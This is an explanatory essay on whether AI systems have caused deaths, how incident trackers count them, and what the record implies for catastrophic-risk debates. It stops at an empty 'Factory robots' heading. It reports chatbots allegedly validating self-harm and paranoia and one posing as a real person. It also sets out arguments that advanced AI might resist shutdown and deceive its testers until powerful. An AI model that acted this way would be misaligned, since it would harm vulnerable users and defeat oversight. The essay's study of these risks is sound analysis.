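# Whether AI systems have killed anyone, and what present harms show about catastrophic risk

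## What counts as a death caused by AI, and who keeps count

Companies, armies, hospitals and police forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where a mistake can kill. People have died in events that an AI system helped cause, in some ordinary sense of "cause", but nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to AI. The number of deaths is much harder to establish, because those who count them disagree about what AI is, what a cause is and what evidence is good enough. For example, the total changes by 346 depending on whether they count one piece of aircraft software as AI.

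An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, text, decisions or movements, usually after training on data. Present harm is harm that AI systems already in use have done or are doing. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills very many people, a number some laws specify, or does comparable damage. Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An epidemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover.

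There are also official terms for events between a single death and a catastrophe. Globaia's *Already Happening*, an online catalogue of AI harms, summarises definitions that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, published in May 2024. Under these definitions, any AI incident that leads to a death is a "serious AI incident". An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community and tests or exceeds its capacity to cope.

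### Five degrees of involvement

Involvement means that an AI system was present in the events leading to a death, whether or not it caused the death. It comes in five degrees, running roughly from the closest to the most remote:

1. The system's own movement kills. An Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018.
2. A human supervising the system fails to intervene. The Uber car had a safety driver, who was distracted, as the Milwaukee Independent recounts.
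3. The system's words influence a person who dies. A cognitively impaired man suffered fatal injuries after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot whose messages claimed that it was a real person, according to the OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025).
4. A killer uses the system as a tool. Israeli forces have used AI-based systems to identify targets in Gaza.
5. An institution relies on the system's output. Police killed a teenager in a raid in which ShotSpotter, a system that detects gunfire, played a part.

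The last two examples come from *Death by AI*, Tuovinen's survey of fatal incidents from the University of Oulu in Finland. Herzberg's death shows that one event can fall under two degrees at once. The kind of system matters in road deaths. An automated driving system does all the driving in its permitted area, without needing a human at the wheel. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and stays responsible, so nearly every death with driver assistance involves a human who did not intervene in time.

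One could also order the cases by the number of human steps between a system's output and the death. In *On Defining "Killer AI"*, Summers and Coronado (2023) call each step a "reaction", meaning a decision by someone outside the system on which the next step depends. They count one reaction in the case of Molly Russell, a girl who took her own life in 2017. By their account, a coroner's inquest found that Instagram's and Pinterest's algorithms had flooded her feeds with material romanticising self-harm. They count two for a drug-discovery program that listed 40,000 toxic compounds in six hours after a researcher repurposed it to look for them, because someone would still have to make the chemical and someone would have to release it.

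Summers and Coronado hold a system directly responsible when the number of reactions between its output and the harm falls below a threshold, and they raise the threshold as the possible harm grows. This is a reasonable rule for assigning blame, since people who build dangerous things should take more care. But it is a poor measure of causation, because the number of reactions between an output and a death doesn't depend on how many people might have died.

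### Three tests of causation

A but-for cause is one without which the death would not have happened. A legal cause is one close enough to the harm for a court to hold someone liable. Summers and Coronado treat the two as the same, but courts normally consider them separately, because almost any death has many but-for causes, such as the victim's parents having met, and only a few for which anyone should be held responsible. A third test, for populations rather than individual deaths, is whether more people die in a population that uses the system than would have died without it. That test needs a base rate, which is how often something happens in a population before anyone considers a suspected cause.

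An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A city's ambulance service installs an AI system that ranks emergency calls by urgency. It ranks one man's call too low, so his ambulance leaves twenty minutes late. While the ambulance is taking him to hospital, a drunk driver runs a red light and hits it, killing him. Doctors later agree that the delay alone would not have killed him.

If the ambulance had left on time, it would have passed the junction before the drunk driver got there, so the ranking is a but-for cause of the man's death. A court could well decline to call it a legal cause, because leaving late made a collision no more likely than leaving on time. Before the city adopted the system, about 1,000 emergency patients died each year. In the year after, 850 died, because ambulances were reaching the sickest callers sooner. A yearly count of that size varies by chance by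 about 30 either way (roughly the square root of 1,000), so a fall of 150 is hard to attribute to chance. If nothing else changed, the system saved about 150 lives on balance, with this man's death counted among the 850.

If deaths had instead risen to 1,150, the same population comparison would point to about 150 extra deaths, but nobody could say which of the 1,150 they were. The but-for test identifies individual victims but doesn't give a total.

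Those who keep count use different tests for linking a harm to an AI system. The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit catalogue that editors compile from public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells those editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system's involvement. The system need not be the main cause. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, requires a "direct link" between the system's behaviour and the harm. The OECD's looser definition includes any event where an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm.

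None of these tests measures deaths across a population. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to classify a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue", not an incident. If an algorithm raised the death rate of a group of patients by two per cent, but no one could identify a particular patient whose death it caused, the database would record none of those deaths.

### Whether the Boeing 737 MAX software was AI

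Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 (dates from the Belfer Center's *Boeing 737 Max Crashes*). Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that pushes the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passes a threshold. On the Lion Air flight, the left-hand sensor for this angle read about 20 degrees higher than the right-hand one; on the Ethiopian flight, the gap was about 59 degrees. MCAS acted on the false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought it. Ethiopian investigators, in a report quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3*, named MCAS's nose-down commands, together with the faulty sensor input, as the most probable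 cause of the second crash.

So MCAS clearly passes the but-for test, but the trackers' case for calling it AI is weaker. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) classes MCAS as AI because it "makes automated decisions based on sensor data", which is also true of a thermostat. A language model wrote that explanation, and it is hard to reconcile with the OECD's own definition, which requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. Annotators at the AI Incident Database were more careful. They noted that it was unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or only sophisticated rules, and the case stayed in the database. The database's founders had expected such difficulties. Its criteria page explains that no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence, and that its rules for admission will therefore develop case by case.

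MCAS is better left out of a count of AI deaths, because software that acts when a number crosses a threshold infers very little. Anyone who includes it should, in fairness, include other rule-based automation too. Industrial robots, for instance, typically run on traditional programming, as Tuovinen points out, and a substantial part of the fatal robot incidents he found did not involve AI control. The count would then become a history of automation accidents. The crashes are still relevant to AI. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) cites a US government inspector who found that the aviation regulator's procedures did not ensure enough independence among those who certified the aircraft, and such weak oversight can let a flawed AI system through just as easily.

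### Whether failing to prevent a death counts

Few people would excuse a fatal crash on the ground that a self-driving car only failed to brake, since the car also hit the victim. Cases are harder to judge when a system fails to prevent a death from a danger that came from elsewhere. Tuovinen lists a suicide-prevention system for veterans among systems meant to protect life that failed or did the opposite. If such a system overlooks a veteran who then dies, it is unclear whether the system contributed to the death.

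The answer depends on what the event is compared with. If the system had never existed, no one would have flagged the veteran either and he would still have died, but if it had worked as intended, he might have lived. Atherton and McGregor use both comparisons without choosing between them. In the short version of their test, they compare the event with what would have happened "without the AI system", and in the longer version, with what would have happened without its "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". The two comparisons give the same answer for a crash but can give opposite answers for a missed warning. In practice, the database includes omissions and failed detections.

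A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026 shows how broadly a death caused by AI can be defined. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page lists the shooting as an incident. OpenAI's systems had flagged conversations in which a user, whom the company later identified as the suspect, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. The company reviewed the conversations and banned the account but did not alert the police, because it saw no credible and imminent threat. On this account, the automated detection worked, and critics object to a decision made by people at the company. The same page has an entry on a lawsuit over a Montreal woman's suicide. The suit alleges that ChatGPT validated her thoughts of self-harm and failed to trigger human review. The first allegation concerns something the system did, so it would matter even if omissions did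 not count.

A sensible rule is to count a death from an AI system's failure to act when preventing the death was the system's job, or when the system had helped create the danger. Without such a limit, every death that a better program could have prevented would count as a death caused by AI. A count that included those deaths should also include the people AI systems have saved, whom none of the trackers record.

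### Who keeps count

The AI Incident Database opened in November 2020. Anyone may submit a document, and human editors then check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one adequate source. An allegation is enough for an entry. Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not adjudicate the claims it records, and many of its titles use "allegedly" or "reportedly". For example, the entry on a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon who died in April 2026 is based on his parents' claims in a lawsuit against OpenAI, not on a court finding.

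Editors attach many reports to one incident, so the size of the database is easy to misread. The Tumbler Ridge entry has 45 reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. Hoffmann counted more than 1,200 incidents a year later, and by late November 2026 the numbering had reached 1783. Globaia gives a figure of over 5,000 entries, which fits reports better than incidents. None of these figures measures deaths, because the incidents include near misses and a dispute over song lyrics, and a single incident can include several deaths. One early entry, for example, is a collection of Tesla crashes.

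The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor compiles entries from news reports. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that concern AI into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. They also write each entry's title and summary and judge whether a new event matches an old one. From about 1,000 events a day, the process identifies around 10 incidents and hazards according to one passage and 30 according to another. The OECD does not verify the news stories, and it warns that entries do not represent its official views.

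Academic trackers mostly use these same collections. Tuovinen searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a repository that also covers non-AI automation, for words such as "fatal" and "suicide". He added incidents that the OECD monitor had given the severity label "death". He found over 50 incidents involving robots, including well over 30 fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles. Most of those vehicles were Teslas, and in many cases it was unclear whether Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was on. About 15 more incidents were military. He knew of only two cases in which people suspected a chatbot of driving someone to suicide, and he calls his findings tentative. Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents to learn how harm happens and did not try to count deaths.

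Volunteers have since collected many more chatbot cases. Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots* covers deaths in which someone has cited a conversation with a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor, which is a broad criterion. The website LLMDeathCount had 23 cases by early 2026, with victims aged 13 to 83, according to a news item from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The jump from two to 23 partly reflects how recent many of the lawsuits are. It also reflects the criteria for inclusion, since a memorial site has little reason to reject a family's case.

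### What news reports miss and what they count twice

All these lists rely heavily on journalism. A death is listed only if somebody notices that software played a part and tells a reporter or a lawyer. A car crash is hard to overlook, but when a patient dies waiting for a transplant, the family may never learn that an algorithm had ranked the patient low on the list. The lists should therefore be most complete for deaths caused by a moving machine and least complete for deaths in which an institution relied on a system's output. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and they warn that a lack of records for a country or sector is not evidence that it has had no incidents. Hoffmann adds that some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships, rarely happen as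 separate events that anyone could enter in a database.

Duplication, by contrast, inflates the count, and the OECD monitor is especially prone to it. Its software attaches new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says a later article is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event", and deaths that lead to investigations and trials stay in the news for years. The 737 MAX crashes have at least two entries, the other being the OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), which was prompted by news of a criminal investigation. Adding the deaths from both entries would count the same 346 people twice. The AI Incident Database undercounts these deaths. Its entry gives only the 189 dead of the Lion Air flight and lists the Ethiopian crash underneath as an unreviewed "variant".

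Even four days can be too long for the matching to work. In August 2025 a former technology executive in Connecticut killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT affirmed his paranoid beliefs, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025). A day later the monitor entered the deaths again, together with the unrelated suicide of a teenager, as the OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025). In December dozens of outlets carried a story about psychiatrists who connect chatbots with psychosis. The monitor recorded it as one incident, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, which includes several suicides and a murder, apparently the Connecticut one again.

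These lists omit some deaths and include duplicates and unproven allegations, so a total from any of them is neither a minimum nor a maximum. They are good evidence that particular kinds of death have occurred or been alleged. They cannot show which systems are more dangerous, because they do not record how many people used each system without harm.

### Why no official total exists

No government agency, international watchdog or industry group maintains a public database of deaths attributable to AI, according to the Milwaukee Independent, a regional news site. That is a weak source for so broad a claim, but the trackers' own accounts are consistent with it. An official count would need an agreed definition, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that no consensus on the meaning of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025. It would also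 need someone to investigate whether AI was involved, because a death certificate gives a medical cause and ordinarily has no place for software that ranked a patient or talked to him before he died. The company that made the system usually holds the evidence that could settle the matter, such as chat logs and vehicle data, and it has little to gain from a finding against itself.

The OECD comes closest to keeping an official count. It is preparing to accept direct submissions to its monitor. It also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which would give the monitor findings as well as news reports for the first time.

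## Four views of what the record means

An exact count of the deaths would still leave open how likely a far larger disaster is and how much effort should go into preventing one. People who accept much the same facts about crashes and lawsuits disagree about both. Some hold that present harms should come first, whatever the chance of a catastrophe. Some take the small number of deaths as evidence that fears of catastrophe are inflated, while others think it settles very little. Others see present harms and catastrophe as one problem. These views rest on different premises, which is easy to miss because many people combine them.

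Much of the argument goes back to May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included some of the field's best-known researchers, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists the main complaints about this and similar warnings: that the risk is speculative, that talk of it diverts attention from real harms, that companies are using it to avoid regulation, that it would deprive society of AI's benefits, and that it feeds the hype. These complaints need different evidence, because whether a risk is speculative doesn't determine whether talk of it is a distraction.

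### Putting present harms first

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, are two of the most prominent critics of the warnings. According to Sætra and Danaher, Bender accused those who issued them of "ridiculous distraction tactics" and of overlooking years of work by critics of AI. Gebru has linked the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology grounded in eugenics. Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued that people should attend to matters such as privacy, bias and environmental damage because these are "actually happening".

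The fullest version of the argument is an essay for Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Three of its four authors are academics in Montreal, and Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. With a premise about the victims that other critics stress more, the case is:

1. AI systems already harm people through surveillance, manipulation and biased decisions, and researchers have documented these harms.
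2. The victims are identifiable, and many have little power against the companies and governments that use the systems.
3. People can reduce these harms now, whereas nobody can test a remedy on a system that does not exist.
4. Governments, researchers and the public have limited money and attention, so effort spent on one problem is unavailable for another.
5. Therefore present harms should take priority over extinction by a hypothetical superintelligence, meaning an AI system better than people at almost any cognitive task.

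The argument depends most on premise 4, because anyone with unlimited time and money could deal with every danger. Richards and colleagues defend it with ordinary facts about institutions. A government passes only so many laws a year, and an academic can study only so many dangers. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so a frightening enough idea can get more attention than the evidence justifies. A rule written for the wrong danger may even do damage. Limits on the open release of AI models would make sense as protection against a superintelligence, but they could obstruct efforts to make AI transparent and to prevent monopolies.

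From this they conclude that a focus on extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true." Premise 4 alone does not support that asymmetry, because if attention is finite, work on biased hiring software also takes time away from work on extinction. They also need their further claim that work on present harms would help to prevent an extinction. For example, a superintelligence might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They propose to counter this by training people and developing software against the manipulation that already occurs, as companies do against phishing emails.

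They think the world can wait because AI would have to pass a series of what they call checkpoints before it could drive people to extinction. One species has driven another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. To compete with people, AI would have to manage without them, and at present people supply its electricity, chips and repairs. Someone would first have to automate mining, shipping, chip factories and power plants. To hunt people, AI would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments would have to give it. It could alter the climate only through data centres, which people build. Each of these steps would take time, so people could intervene before the danger became acute. This assumes that people would recognise a checkpoint when they reached it and agree to stop, even if the next step was profitable.

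Richards and colleagues take large disasters more seriously than their title suggests. They accept that AI could accidentally contribute to the deaths of "potentially even millions" of people, for instance if a government built it into nuclear weapons, and they think a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. They would let some research on extinction from AI continue, but they object to making that risk a global priority. They compare it with an asteroid strike, a known threat to humanity on which governments spend relatively little. The comparison has a weakness, because astronomers can track asteroids and calculate the chance that one will hit, while nobody can do the same for a superintelligence.

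AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that scrutinises automated systems, holds a milder version of the view. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but reject policies built around artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with cognitive abilities as general as a person's. They argue that once people treat AGI as inevitable, the public debates only how to control it, and no longer which AI systems society wants. They also criticise longtermism, the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions, because its arithmetic can make any present injustice look negligible beside a small chance of extinction. In their view, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, so it matters who the victims are as well as how many there are.

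These critics' argument does not depend on a low death toll. They mostly emphasise discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, which rarely kill anyone directly. If AI had killed far more people than anyone has counted, the case for putting present harms first would be stronger.

### The low toll as a reason for calm

The record is a reason for calm, by contrast, only if the death toll is low. Fortune (2023) carried the argument that COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people and the atomic bombs probably more than 200,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas familiar problems with AI, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs, were "hardly cataclysmic". AI has killed people, so the comparison depends on those deaths being few beside the deaths from pandemics and nuclear war, the dangers with which the Center for AI Safety had grouped AI.

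A complete argument needs more than a comparison of death tolls:

1. Powerful technologies have usually taken decades to spread, and people have discovered their dangers along the way.
2. As dangers appear, regulators, companies and customers respond to them.
3. AI has so far killed few people compared with pandemics or nuclear weapons.
4. The case for a sudden catastrophe rests on untested theories about future systems.
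5. Therefore fears of catastrophe are probably inflated, and society can deal with AI much as it has dealt with other technologies.

Few people defend every step. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. The most developed case for premises 1 and 2 is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still consider AI important.

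Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from developing products that use it, and both from adoption. A laboratory may improve a method quickly, but someone must then turn it into a useful product, and organisations must change how they work before it has much effect. Electric dynamos were widespread but did not show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

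The need for safety slows adoption further. The program AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated driving and data collection, but this took over two decades because developers could not let them learn from unlimited mistakes on public roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor give much the same answer to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, an AI system pursues its goal of making as many paperclips as possible by taking over the world's resources, including those people need to survive. They reply that a system would have to handle small errands sensibly long before an organisation trusted it with that much power. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop quickly and it stole them, its owners would shut it down. A system that only pretended to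 behave well might pass such tests. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, partly with the help of AI.

They classify catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative risk". Misalignment means that a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on future events that no measurement is likely to reveal.

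Narayanan and Kapoor base this argument on how technology spreads, not on the number of deaths. Using the number of deaths would be difficult for them, because they hold that nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe without a group of similar past events from which to calculate it, and no such group exists. If they are right, the past cannot justify a low probability any more than a high one. They offer no figure and recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong through measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattack. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although weapons are one of the main ways AI systems can contribute to deaths.

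In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine could redesign itself faster than engineers could, and that each version would be better at designing the next. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argues that sixty years later nobody had observed sustained self-improvement of this kind, strategic awareness, or lethal misalignment that engineers could not correct. El Louadi thinks that this "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism", meaning that people should lower the probability they give to a catastrophe soon.

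His evidence is uneven. He points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold, a figure that relies on his projection for 2025. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. He also concedes that data ending in 2025 do not rule out a later acceleration. Arguments from what AI has not yet done need to be rechecked with each new generation of systems.

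*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that estimates should start from a longer record, that of how often humanity has died out. This base rate is zero, though the post cautions that the past can tell us only so much. The caveat should be stronger, since nobody could have been alive to observe any other base rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed their focus more than their opinions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, they announced that they would write less about the present and near-term effects of AI and more about the medium term. They renamed their newsletter, previously AI Snake Oil, to match. They also regretted not having made clear that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as for potential catastrophes. They observed that so-called AI psychosis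 had surprised most people, while the election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened. Dangers did appear along the way, but they were not the ones people had prepared for, which is a problem for anyone who relies on premise 1.

Some readers had moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view because GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, told these readers that they had misunderstood the view. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either.

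### Why the toll might settle little

People who fear a catastrophe can accept that AI has killed few people so far, because they are mostly worried about systems that do not yet exist or are only beginning to. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2002 warning that the makers of the first superintelligence might "give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". Two leading AI researchers have raised similar concerns. Stuart Russell has warned about superintelligence beyond human control, and Yoshua Bengio published an essay in 2023 on how rogue AI systems might arise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim is about something that nobody had built, so it is compatible with any number of deaths so far, including none.

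Their reasoning, with differences of detail and of confidence, is:

1. The danger comes from systems far more capable than those that have produced the record so far.
2. A highly capable system could have almost any goal, and almost any goal would give it reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off.
3. A system with those reasons would do better to behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed.
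4. A catastrophe could therefore come without smaller ones first, and the toll beforehand would be low whether or not the danger was real.
5. So the low toll settles little, and people should prepare before the danger is obvious, because by then it may be too late.

Premise 2 combines two theses that Kasirzadeh sets out. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because resources and survival are useful for nearly any goal. In an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an advanced system tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, takes over the Earth's resources to build more supercomputers. The goal is harmless and the system has no malice, but people need those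 resources too.

This view conflicts with *AI as Normal Technology* over premise 3. If an AI system can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it, good behaviour on small tasks doesn't show how it will behave with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, and can place further defences around it. The strength of premise 3 depends on whether a system could learn to use deception to get past all of these defences without being detected while it was still learning.

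Premise 4 concerns whether the small number of deaths so far can tell us if AI is safe or dangerous. It can't if both safe and dangerous AI would have begun with few deaths, just as the absence of drownings below an unfinished dam doesn't show whether the dam is well designed. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, comes close to making this a matter of definition when he writes that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". But lesser disasters could still come before a decisive event. Supporting premise 4 therefore requires a reason to expect none, which has to come from premise 3 or from a very rapid increase in what AI can do.

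Narayanan and Kapoor's critics concentrate on that speed. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. The group disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could control it safely without first aligning its goals with theirs. It also objects to labelling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. That objection is a good one, because dangers from an unbuilt technology are almost bound to be uncertain at first, including any that later prove real, but it doesn't show that this particular danger is real.

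*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even though AI's effects may well be gradual at first, this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The post also shows that opposing views of AI can support the same policies. It allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for nearly the opposite reason: if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow the development of defences.

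In a cruder dispute, sceptics sometimes dismiss extinction by AI because it comes from novels and films. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, another online post, answers that many present harms do too. In a 1958 story, a machine's drawing won an art competition, and in 2022 an AI-generated image won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In another 1958 story, a computer predicted crimes and officials detained a man for one he had not committed. A commenter pointed out that the post misses the sceptics' better argument, which is that nobody has described a route to extinction using only well-understood phenomena. Nobody is preparing for teleportation, for example, which also began in science fiction.

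Those who argue that the toll settles little should say what evidence would settle more, or nothing could ever count against their view. They have made some predictions that others can check. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described what he expected by 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, and he conceded as much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They have taken part in attempts to agree on indicators that might decide between the two outlooks, and in 2025 they were drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team on the points they share.

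### Treating both as one problem

Even people who care about both kinds of harm tend to keep them apart. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about existential risk, said in a 2023 interview that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious", by Kasirzadeh's account. She and, in another way, Sætra and Danaher argue against the separation. Their arguments combine as follows:

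1. Harms that look small or local can weaken institutions on which a whole society depends.
2. A weakened society can collapse under a shock that a healthy one would survive.
3. Organisations routinely manage frequent small risks and rare large ones at the same time.
4. Some measures, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI, would reduce both kinds of risk.
5. So society should handle present harms and catastrophic risk together.

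Kasirzadeh supplies the first two premises. She uses "decisive hypothesis" for the usual picture of an AI takeover, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples civilisation. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this process to climate change, in which individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a dangerous total.

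The mechanism has four stages. It begins with a small disturbance, such as an error in one AI system. The disturbance spreads through connections, for example when other systems use the faulty output. It then grows, because each system adds to the error or feeds it back to where it started. Finally, the network crosses a threshold and changes abruptly. Power grids already fail this way when the loss of one station overloads the others.

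To show how this could happen to a society, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens closely and respond to resistance with more surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A civilisation could survive any one of these problems, but people who have lost their work and trust neither the news nor the government would cope badly with an epidemic or a long power cut.

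On this hypothesis, the number of deaths so far is a poor measure of danger. It can understate the danger because lost trust and weakened institutions may cause no deaths until late in the process, and it can overstate the danger because one fatal crash does not bring a society measurably closer to collapse.

The scenario shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, not that it is likely. Societies absorb a great deal of trouble, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. The hypothesis would be more useful with a way to tell how close a society is to the threshold. She suggests what such a measure would have to consider, including historical precedents and expert opinion, but leaves the thresholds to later work. Until someone provides them, an observer cannot distinguish the early stages of a collapse from the ordinary difficulties of a new technology.

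Müller and Spielkamp describe a path similar to Kasirzadeh's, in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and humanity can no longer respond to threats to its existence. Narayanan and Kapoor say the risks they consider most important, such as inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power, correspond roughly to her accumulative risks. They differ from her in blaming the present course of capitalism more than cyberattackers and other malicious actors, and in thinking such harms unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

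Sætra and Danaher argue for the third premise by comparison with ordinary business practice. A chemical company may face spills this year and, in the longer term, the end of the carbon-intensive process on which it depends. Competent managers would prepare for both, in proportion to each risk, rather than choose between them. For AI, Sætra and Danaher chart risks by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Managers can then tolerate each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Society could acknowledge the risk of extinction and, for now, tolerate it.

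This procedure is sensible for people who already accept that both risks belong on the chart. It does not tell them where to put extinction, and the position matters a great deal when the impact is so large. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the likelihood. Müller and Spielkamp doubt that the two sides can cooperate as long as longtermists value preventing extinction so highly that no present harm can compare. Bender has said that people who worry about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who worry about present harms. Sætra and Danaher admit that critics who see a political agenda behind talk of extinction are unlikely to fill in a chart with their opponents. For these critics, they mention a more modest option that two other researchers had suggested, a truce limited to measures both sides want, such as the audits and military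 bans of premise 4.

### The questions on which they part

Some of this disagreement is about facts that better evidence could settle, and some is about values. It comes down to five questions:

1. How many deaths have AI systems caused, and of what kinds? The argument for calm depends on the answer most directly.
2. How much can a short record without a great disaster reveal about the chance of one? El Louadi thinks it should lower our estimate, whereas those who expect a dangerous system to behave well at first think it reveals almost nothing.
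3. Will more advanced systems fail in the ways that today's systems fail, and slowly enough for institutions to respond? Narayanan and Kapoor expect so, and the AI Futures Project does not.
4. Does attention to catastrophe really take attention and money away from present harms? Richards and colleagues rely on this distraction argument, while Sætra and Danaher leave open whether regulators' attention is that scarce.
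5. How should anyone weigh a known harm to identifiable people against an uncertain harm to everyone? Even people who agreed on every fact could still give different answers.

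## Deaths involving self-driving cars, driver assistance and robots

The best-documented deaths linked to AI involve vehicles and robots, because a crash leaves wreckage and a data log, and officials usually investigate it. In many of these cases, though, the machine did not use AI, or it did but the AI did not cause the death.

### Factory robots

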